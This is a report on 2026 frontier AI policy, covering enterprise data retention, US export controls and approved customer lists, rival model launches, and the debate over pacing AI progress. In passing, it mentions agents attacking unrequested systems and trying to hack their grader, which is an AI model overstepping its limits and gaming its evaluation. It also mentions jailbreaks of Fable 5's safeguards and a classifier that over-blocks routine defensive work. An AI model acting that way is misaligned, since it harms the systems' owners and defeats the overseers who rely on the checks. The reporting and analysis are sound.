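Microsoft began selling Fable 5 to its customers at launch but kept it from its own employees while its lawyers examined the retention rule, Warren reported a day later. On 14 September Reuters relayed a news report, based on anonymous sources, about three other companies:

- Palantir, a data analysis company with many government customers, wanted an irrevocable guarantee of zero retention before it would offer Anthropic's models through its software.
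- Nvidia used Anthropic's models only for less sensitive tasks and relied on its own Nemotron models for internal work.
- Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that works for the US government, barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that a large US utility had planned to test whether Fable could run its core power infrastructure, but cancelled the test because Anthropic would not agree to irrevocable zero data retention.

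Some of these companies feared that AI developers would train models on their intellectual property. Anthropic's promise not to do so addresses that fear if customers believe it, but it does not help a law firm or bank that must control who holds its clients' information. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that a business may have to notify all of its own customers and amend contracts before another company can store their data. Some businesses also have rules about who may read certain documents, such as privileged legal material or reports on drug safety, and these rules would exclude even a careful reviewer at Anthropic.

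In June, Anthropic made its best model available only on terms that overrode customers' zero-retention agreement, which helps explain the demand for an irrevocable guarantee. A new agreement that Anthropic could also override would give little assurance to a company planning to build its products around the model.

Several security professionals consider the objections excessive. In Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns*, John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills, compares the objections to early worries about cloud computing and notes that companies already keep logs of their email and databases. He recommends that anyone with data too sensitive for 30-day retention run an open-weight model on their own machines. Steven Swift of Suzu Labs argues that a developer can hardly build adequate safeguards against new kinds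 of abuse without logs.

Strand is right that logging is normal, but a company usually controls its own email logs or chooses who stores them. His alternative, running an open-weight model on the customer's own machines, also reduces safety because no AI developer monitors how the model is used. A strict logging rule can therefore reduce overall monitoring if enough customers leave.

### What Anthropic conceded

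OpenAI offered these customers an alternative on 19 August. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced that eligible businesses could keep zero data retention for its most advanced models. The company was also testing Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns of misuse across related interactions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal.

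Anthropic announced its own solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. It still requires a record of how customers use the model, but an eligible customer can store that record in its own cloud account and control the encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search the record for signs of serious misuse and send any warnings directly to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the record.

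| | Rule from June | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the logs | Anthropic or the cloud company that sells the model | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| Who searches them for misuse | Anthropic's automated systems | Anthropic's automated systems |
| Who investigates a warning | Approved reviewers at Anthropic | The customer's own staff |

The new system was not ready in September, so Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, until it was ready. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says the exemption on its platform runs until 31 December 2026 and covers only internal use. Other customers still have to accept at least 30 days of retention by default.

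Anthropic gave up more in the temporary arrangement than in the permanent one. For several months it would lack the logs it had described as essential for detecting some attacks. Large banks are unlikely to attack anyone, but Anthropic had warned that criminals were stealing business customers' login details. A thief using an exempt account would have been harder to detect than one using an ordinary account.

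The permanent system keeps most of the monitoring, but Anthropic depends on the customer to act on warnings. A company will usually want to stop a thief who is using its account, but it may be less eager to investigate its own senior staff or tell Anthropic about an embarrassing mistake. Separate records could also make it harder to recognise an attacker who spreads a campaign across several companies' accounts, since each company would see only part of it.

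### Bargaining over the safeguard itself

The evidence that commercial pressure influenced Anthropic is much stronger for its change in data retention policy than for the June release date. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists data retention among the customer complaints the company was addressing. Anthropic designed the new system with more than 100 customers, including a group of security chiefs from the largest US banks. Those discussions must have started well before OpenAI's announcement, which came only 13 days before Anthropic's. OpenAI's offer may still have hurried Anthropic, particularly into granting zero retention before its new system was ready. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes both the complaints and OpenAI's offer but does not separate their effects.

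The customers objected to Anthropic's logs because logging exposed their secrets, not because they wanted to hack. Logging mostly protected the potential victims of other users. The classifiers caused customers less trouble, since most businesses rarely need an exploit or a virus design. Customers had good reason to bargain over a safeguard that burdened them and brought them little benefit, and the potential victims of an attack had no part in the negotiations.

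In this case the bargaining also improved the safeguard. Anthropic could have tried designing customer-controlled logs before June, but it launched with a simpler rule that many regulated companies could not work under. When they objected, Anthropic had to consider whether it needed to hold the data or only to search it. A small company with the same objection had far less influence. *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026) warned professionals about putting sensitive documents into Fable 5, and that warning applied to small practices as well as to the banks that later helped design the alternative.

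The demand for an irrevocable guarantee is harder to meet. Anthropic refused to give the utility one, and OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero retention even for customers it has already approved. Without that right, a developer that discovered a new kind of attack would have to either keep serving those customers without logging or stop selling them the model.

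## When the US government chose the customers

Anthropic could settle the dispute over logs because it controlled its own terms of sale, but it had less control over who could buy its strongest models. From April 2026 the US government objected to some customers, barred others, and asked OpenAI to release a model to a short list of customers. Companies wanted these models as much as before, but they needed the government's consent as well as the developer's.

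### The White House objects to 70 more organisations

In April Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organisations to Project Glasswing, for a total of about 120. White House officials told the company they opposed the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. They worried about security, and Anthropic had just begun investigating unauthorised use of Mythos Preview. Some also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the extra organisations without hampering the government's use of the model.

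The government was a customer too, and the officials who worried about computing power didn't want to share scarce capacity with 70 others. Their objection had nothing to do with how dangerous the model was. It may also explain why British banks were still waiting in late May, when Andrew Bailey blamed the delay on the US administration.

The White House's opposition did not hold Anthropic back for long. On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations, more than twice the number the White House had opposed adding. By then Anthropic had spent about six weeks in talks with several government departments.

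### A voluntary review

On the same day, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. Officials had argued for weeks over how strict the order should be and whether to make it mandatory.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to design a voluntary process with three parts:

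- The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of hacking ability, whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
- The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
- The developer and the government work together to select those partners.

In the order, the 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners, so even a launch to a few approved customers could wait a month. Press reports often described it instead as a review before public release.

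The order also states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing system. This gave developers only limited reassurance, because the government kept its powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The directive of 12 June

On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive covering Fable 5, the public version of a model, and Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using them, whether abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

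Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and all eight models Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration.

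At least one outside expert agreed with Anthropic, which was defending its own product. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for the AI security company Corridor, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models. If he and Anthropic were right, the directive did not deny attackers any capability, because they could still use GPT-5.5.

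A minor jailbreak can lead to a more serious one. Testers at Britain's AI Security Institute had quickly built on theirs to get further past Fable 5's safeguards, and officials may have feared a similar progression. That would have been a reason to ask Anthropic for a quick repair, but it does not explain why the rule depended on nationality, since a jailbreak is equally useful to American and foreign criminals.

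The directive affected some defenders more than others. Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos were among the organisations that kept access to the older Mythos Preview, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). ENISA was among those left without access.

### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) puts their number at more than 100. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if officials trusted known American customers more than Anthropic's classifiers.

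The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

| Model | First outside customers | Government restriction | Access afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | General public, 9 June | Offline from 12 June | General public again from 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | Approved organisations, 9 June | Offline from 12 June | More than 100 US organisations from 26 June; no general release |
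| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | About 20 approved customers, 26 June | Limited preview at the government's request | General public from 9 July |

Anthropic made concessions to get Fable 5 back on sale. It trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also promised government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help them, and significant computing power.

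Commercial pressure therefore pushed Anthropic towards stricter safeguards, because a company that can't sell its best model until a regulator is satisfied has a strong reason to satisfy the regulator quickly. Stricter safeguards aren't always better, though. By Anthropic's account, the new classifier blocked harmless, routine defensive work, and customers had to put up with the extra false alarms.

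The directive also applied to only one company. While Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI could keep selling GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could find the same flaws. If the government had held every developer to the same standard, none of them would have gained customers from another's suspension. Anthropic reached the same conclusion and called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

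### OpenAI's short list

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to the public in late June. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the one responsible for science and technology policy, had asked the company to begin with a small set of approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

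OpenAI complied the next day. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a preview of three models: Sol, the strongest, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that about 20 customers had approval at first. OpenAI did not name them.

The company complied but objected publicly. It wrote that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, defenders and foreign partners. It accepted the preview as the quickest route to a wider launch. Sam Altman had told employees he hoped to release the model a couple of weeks later.

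OpenAI also gave its own reason for releasing GPT-5.6 in phases. The model had not reached the Critical threshold for hacking, but OpenAI could not predict every way people might combine it with other tools. Altman's post on the day of the launch is better evidence of what the company would have done without government involvement than this explanation, which sounds like one for an ordinary staged release. In the post, quoted by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, he called the preview "bad news" and said that it replaced an open launch.

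Quartz (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre evaluated the models and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI then expanded the preview worldwide and released all three models to the public on 9 July, only 13 days after the first customers got them.

### Did the government approve releases?

In July a White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve AI releases. The official said that testing and meetings were voluntary and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". Two anonymous sources said the opposite in the same CNBC article, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

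The denial does not fit what happened to Anthropic. The June directive was legally binding, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only after the government approved.

The denial may be legally correct for OpenAI, since the White House made a request. But Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* cites an Axios report that the Commerce Department had approved the wider release after further testing. The Center for American Progress calls the arrangement equivalent to a licensing regime and argues that OpenAI's agreement was hardly voluntary, since the company had surely noticed what happened to Anthropic.

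That argument is persuasive, but it omits that OpenAI, according to Axios' source, had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic's shutdown. In early May, sources at several leading AI companies had already told Axios that they were cooperating with a White House testing effort, which Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described as partly a way to avoid harsher measures. The directive against Anthropic later made refusal look riskier.

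CNBC's sources also described a lasting role for the government in choosing customers. The administration had just launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which government and companies would find and repair software flaws. One source said it would also give the White House approval over which companies could use new models, and another said partner lists like those of Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak would need explicit government approval. This would considerably expand the clearinghouse's job under the June order, which was only to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches.

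The administration's critics included allies such as David Sacks, its former AI adviser, who warned that restricting access would undermine a strategy of winning the AI race through innovation, according to *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (Axios, 2026). *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reports that at least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to the government in protest. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

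### A place on the trusted partner list

On 4 August, White House staff showed leading AI companies the framework that the June order had called for. The administration did not publish it, so outsiders know about it mostly from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Axios could not establish who the trusted partners would be, or whether foreign governments could qualify.

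A trusted partner gets a covered model before the public does, but the value of this access depends on the model. For GPT-5.6, it was a head start of at most 13 days. Mythos 5 never went on general sale, so approved organisations had a model that others could not buy.

The benefit of early access also depends on what the partner may do with the model. Anthropic limited Glasswing participants to security work. OpenAI's announcement set no such limit on the GPT-5.6 preview, and it advertised the models for coding and biology as well as security. A software company among the first 20 customers could therefore have used Sol to build its products while its competitors waited. OpenAI listed ordinary prices for the models, with Sol at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At those prices, it did not appear to be charging extra for the head start, so most of the benefit went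 to the customers on the list.

By September companies were competing for places. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said membership was possibly one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America", but found that many people outside the administration were confused about how the programme worked.

Under the June order, early access should promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, aims broad enough to cover a power company, a bank or almost any software firm. The order contains no application procedure, no deadline for a decision and no right of appeal. A company could ask a developer to recommend it to the government, since OpenAI shared its list of partners with officials. It could also approach officials directly, as Japan's three largest banks had done in May. Both routes favour companies that already have good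 contacts.

Elsewhere, the order tells the Department of Homeland Security to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These smaller organisations are among the defenders that a developer's own list is most likely to miss. A government could correct that bias, but no one can check whether it has if the list is unpublished.

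Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained in June that political appointees were deciding "who's in and who's out" company by company. The Center for American Progress fears that a president could use such power to punish enemies. Secrecy makes that charge hard to prove or rebut. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but saw none to hide how the programme works.

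The secrecy is also a problem for developers outside the process, and Fortune (2026) reports that smaller AI labs were unhappy with it. A company that doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether its next model will need a month of review, so it can't confidently promise customers a launch date.

### Britain's testers lose their early access

The US government's wish to go first also affected safety testers. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

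Later that month the institute reportedly also did not get early access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna. ITPro cites a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with foreign partners until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model".

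That policy cannot have been a complete ban, because the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The official may have meant only that American testers go first. Even so, a few weeks' delay can make a foreign test useless to a developer deciding whether to launch. Once a model is on general sale, the institute can still find flaws in its safeguards, but the developer must repair them while criminals are looking for the same flaws. The institute cannot even buy access to a restricted model such as Mythos 5.1 as an ordinary customer.

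British officials quoted by the Financial Times saw a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies, but if Politico's sources are right, the companies were following a government request. They stood to gain little commercially from excluding an expert tester that charged nothing, except that its findings might delay a launch. Each also had good reason to avoid another dispute with the US government.

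### Customers spread their bets

Anthropic switched Fable 5 off after only three days on sale, so few companies can have depended on it yet. Those that did could still use Opus 4.8. The shutdown mattered more as a warning that a product could disappear overnight. Haitham Mengad, co-founder of the music start-up Stems Labs, told AFP that losing Fable made him see how dependent he had become, and called the episode "a powerful moment" for considering open models.

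The AFP article, published by Dawn, reports usage figures from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to many different models. The combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI there fell from 55% in January to 33% by June. By then DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, was clearly ahead of every other developer.

Something other than the government's restrictions must have caused much of that fall. The directive came on 12 June and the GPT-5.6 preview on 26 June, so the restrictions could have affected only the last few weeks of the six-month period.

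Price is the most likely cause. AFP reports that open models were already gaining users because closed ones kept getting more expensive. Around the time of the shutdown, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2, which businesses could download for free and run on their own servers. It performed nearly as well as the leading American models on several tests. A customer could have switched to it that week because of the price, the shutdown or both.

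OpenRouter is also an unusual market. Its customers can easily change models, and a large company with its own Anthropic contract may never appear in its figures. A falling share alone is weak evidence of falling sales, because total traffic may have grown. With a hypothetical doubling of traffic between January and June, the three American companies would have handled 20% more requests in June than in January, even though their share fell from 55% to 33%. Anthropic's total revenue grew rapidly in the same six months.

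Weekly figures would be a better test. If the restrictions drove customers away, the American companies' share should have dropped suddenly after 12 June and partly recovered when Fable 5 returned on 1 July. If price was responsible, the decline should have been steadier and continued after that date.

Companies were already using several suppliers before the restrictions. Oren Michels, chief executive of the software company Barndoor AI, told AFP that a large company might have bought from only one AI developer a year and a half earlier, but that nobody does so now. He also thought that depending on a single frontier model made a product much less reliable. The restrictions probably strengthened this habit. Foreign governments were also worried about dependence, and at the G7 summit in June, leaders discussed "tech sovereignty" as a way to rely less on American companies, according to Axios.

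Customers who did move to open-weight models were usually no longer covered by the developer's classifiers and monitoring. For most businesses, such as a music start-up, this makes little difference to public safety because they would not misuse a model. The danger comes from the few customers who would, and they had reasons to prefer a model without monitoring long before June. Higher demand for open models could still increase the danger indirectly, by giving developers a reason to build stronger ones that attackers can also download.

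The August framework could add to this effect, because it excludes open models and explicitly does not restrict them after release. A closed model with classifiers might wait a month for review while an equally capable open model is released immediately. David Sacks made a similar complaint in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, writing that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules". The Daily Signal later reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models, though an American rule could delay only American releases, not Chinese ones.

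## Rival launches and Anthropic's response, July to September 2026

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the Chinese model that prompted David Sacks's complaint, on 16 July 2026. Eight days later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5. In September it launched Opus 5.5, less than three weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and ten days after Anthropic's chief executive had called on the industry to slow down. Anthropic was releasing models so often that a rival's launch was likely to come shortly before one of them by chance, so the timing is weak evidence that either launch was a reply.

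### Kimi K3 and Opus 5

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot announced it as an open-weight model. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, gives it a score of 57 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines reasoning, coding and knowledge. Kimi K3 ranked third, about level with Opus 4.8 and behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

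| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of running the whole index | Output tokens per second |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi K3 | $3 / $15 | $2,437 | 33 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5 / $25 | $3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | $5,631 | 73 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 was already ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K3, so Anthropic did not need a new model to retake the lead. Opus 4.8 was more exposed because Kimi K3 did about as well for 35% less money, though more slowly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes a model that comes close to Fable 5 at half the price, the same price as Opus 4.8. Opus 5 went to the top of the index with a score of 61. It was a good response to Kimi K3, but any company would want the same improvements in the next version of its mid-priced model.

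Moonshot was a small competitor in July. Its annualized revenue was about $300 million in June, roughly 1% of Anthropic's in the first half of 2026. Within days of the launch, it stopped accepting new subscribers because it could not serve them all. On OpenRouter, the closed models of the four largest US developers handled 23% of traffic in the week of 20 July, down from 62% in January, although their own traffic had almost tripled over that period.

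Investors seem to have worried more about other Chinese developers than about Anthropic. From 15 to 17 July, Zhipu's shares fell 35% and MiniMax's 17%. Futures linked to Anthropic's expected shares fell 1.8%, and those linked to OpenAI's fell 5%. Taboga warns against attributing these falls to Kimi K3, because company earnings, a wider drop in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the US and Iran came at the same time. The futures trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, where a few buyers may set the price. Still, these figures are not evidence that investors were pressing Anthropic for an emergency launch.

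### Do developers keep models in reserve?

Based on the July launches, some commentators suggested that US developers keep a stock of trained models and release one whenever a competitor gets ahead. Taboga considers the order of events consistent with this but adds that "no public evidence confirms it".

Confirming this would require showing that Opus 5 was ready before 16 July and that Anthropic would have launched it later if Kimi K3 had not appeared. The public evidence is only indirect. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives the model's knowledge cutoff as May 2026, meaning that its training data runs to about that month. Anthropic must therefore have been building Opus 5 well before Kimi K3 came out. But the cutoff does not show whether the model was finished and waiting or completed its tests on schedule in late July.

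Developers have models for a while before releasing them. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. The reserve theory also requires that a company leave a finished model unsold until a rival moves. That would usually be expensive, because the company could be earning money from the better model. It makes more sense if the company is short of computing capacity, or if its current model is selling so well that a new one would mostly take sales from it. A weaker version of the theory is easier to believe, in which a developer has a model nearly ready and can shift the release date by a few weeks, and a rival's launch determines the date.

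Chance alone could produce the same pattern. Anthropic launched five major models in the 159 days between 16 April and 22 September: Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. A rival that picked a launch date at random in that period would have had a 25% chance of one of these launches following within eight days, as happened to Moonshot, and a 55% chance of one following within 19 days, as happened to OpenAI in September. With several serious rivals each launching a few times a year, an Anthropic launch will nearly always closely follow a rival's.

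Holding a finished model in reserve would also be less worrying for safety than it sounds, because the developer can test it thoroughly in the meantime and then launch within days without skipping any tests. It would be dangerous to respond to a rival by releasing a model that was due for another month of testing.

Opus 5 had looser safeguards than Fable 5. Its classifiers intervened 85% less often, according to Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 5*. They let customers use the model to analyse source code, but stopped it from looking for flaws in compiled programs. Anthropic had deliberately avoided training Opus 5 on hacking tasks, and the model was worse at them than Mythos 5. Anthropic would have had to make that choice during training, so the lighter classifiers were probably planned, not a concession to Moonshot. Mowshowitz still thought Opus 5 was clearly closer to Mythos 5 than to Opus 4.8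 in dangerous abilities, and expected that avoiding hacking data would not keep future models safe for long.

### GPT-6 Astra and the share offering

OpenAI was a much more serious rival. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance*. These were Anthropic's prices for Fable 5, so the two companies now charged the same for their best public models. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 two days earlier.

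Later that month Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter Astra before its share offering. This is better evidence of competitive pressure than launch dates that fall close together, because it describes Anthropic's deliberations. The offering also gave Anthropic an unusual reason to avoid looking second-best, since a few bad weeks could lower the price it got for its shares. But some investors told Reuters that they did not see Astra as a serious threat to Anthropic. If most investors agreed, Anthropic had less to gain from responding quickly.

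Astra launched too late to have prompted Anthropic to train Opus 5.5. The research organisation METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days before its release on 22 September. Allowing for a public holiday, METR must have started by about 8 September, within five days of Astra's launch, which is too little time to train a frontier model. If Opus 5.5 was the model Reuters had heard about, Anthropic can only have been weighing when to launch it and on what terms.

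### What Amodei proposed

METR was probably still testing on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One reason was that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. The other was his alarm at the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a large group of AI agents attacked computer systems they had not been asked to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the internet.

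His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like that of an employee. They check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
- **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Amodei expected some of this to need government help for legal reasons.
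- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the embedded evaluators, whatever others did. The actual slowing down depended on agreements that did not yet exist.

Amodei also distinguished pacing from a pause. Pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would keep building models but take enough time to align each one with its developer's intentions and add safeguards, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. A slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, in his view, because models were then too weak to reveal much about the problem. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow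 the pace*, he wanted developers to use the time to run their operations more carefully, work on alignment, study what happens inside models, and improve their tests.

Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and said that OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also said research was unlikely to slow, but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would delay releases without slowing development, which is less than Amodei had asked for.

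Governments were less receptive. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Alberto also mentions a more cynical reading, that the essay was marketing for Anthropic's share offering.

The proposal serves a commercial interest even if Amodei was sincere. Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI had pulled ahead of everyone else by September, and a slowdown that applied to all developers would make it easier for both to stay ahead. Amodei himself said that one advantage of coordinated pacing was that developers would not lose their commercial position. This does not make the proposal a bad one, because a safety measure is more likely to last if it does not hurt companies commercially.

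### Calling for a slower pace, then launching

Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released a better model at a lower price. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) presents the model as the company's first release since it called for pacing the frontier.

Anthropic could answer the charge of inconsistency with the argument it had already used for dropping its promise to pause, which is that if one developer stops, the others carry on. If it had held back Opus 5.5 for three months, Astra would still have been on sale, and OpenAI would still have launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, the same day as Opus 5.5. A company that delays alone slows the frontier only if it is well ahead. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* interprets the essay the same way, as saying that pacing has to be coordinated and verifiable because individual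 restraint is not enough.

Opus 5.5 was also a fairly small step in ability. Anthropic rated it at or slightly above Mythos 5.1 in AI research and judged it far from able to replace the company's researchers. On every hacking test Anthropic reported, though, it equalled or beat Mythos 5.1, which was available only to approved partners. Anthropic was therefore putting hacking ability of that level into a cheap public model and relying on classifiers to keep customers from using that ability.

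The reply is right about the speed of the industry but not about the care a company takes with its own models. Amodei had defined pacing partly as giving outsiders time to confirm that a model is aligned and safeguarded. Anthropic could do that alone, losing a few weeks' sales. METR, working through an API rather than as an embedded evaluator, examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and stated that its summary did not assess the model's alignment. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. If Anthropic had held Opus 5.5 until they had examined it, the company would have shown rivals how pacing works in practice.

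Amodei argues that a successful and careful company draws others towards better safety practices, and does so more strongly from the front, though he concedes that being in front also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz makes a broader objection to Anthropic's strategy in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He replies that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to set a good example, which encourages others to race too. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set the example from second place. Amodei believes that it would have less influence there, which is plausible, but nobody knows how much less. Amodei's view gets some support from OpenAI's response to embedded evaluators, since Altman promised within days to adopt this safety measure from a competitor.

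The argument that pacing must be collective holds only while somebody is trying to secure a collective agreement. With Trump opposed, the agreement that would oblige Anthropic to slow down might never come, and the company could keep launching models indefinitely without contradicting the essay. In November Amodei said that halting AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable" but repeated that developers had to slow down.

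### Signs of a hurried launch

A launch rushed to compete with a rival should show signs of it. The developer may release the model earlier than its usual schedule would suggest, give outside testers less time than usual, or publish a system card with little detail. Most seriously, it may drop a safeguard it could not finish.

Anthropic took longer to release Opus 5.5 than either of the two Opus models before it, so the release was not early. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) lists release dates that put 42 days between Opus 4.7 and 4.8, 57 days between Opus 4.8 and 5, and 60 days between Opus 5 and 5.5. Maier also describes users' complaints that Opus 5 buried its answers in explanation and rewrote large parts of a program to fix a small bug. Anthropic advertised clearer writing in Opus 5.5, so these complaints may have influenced the release as much as Astra did. Anthropic also announced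 that smaller models from the same family would follow within weeks, which looks more like a planned series than an improvised response to Astra.

The time for outside testing was normal for the industry. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects published figures for earlier models. An AI model did much of the research, and a person only spot-checked it.

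| Model | Outside evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days |

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most serious risks, twice what METR had. METR called its evaluation preliminary and based its capability testing on five tasks. METR was not paid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. These facts show that the normal schedule is already short, though not that Astra shortened the test. A company can therefore keep to the normal schedule and still be rushing by the standard Amodei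 had just set.

Britain's AI Security Institute is missing from the table's last row, reportedly because the White House wanted US authorities to test the model first. Anthropic did not choose that order, but it could have postponed the launch until the institute had also tested the model. If Anthropic needed the American results before launching, those tests may also have limited how far it could bring the launch forward.

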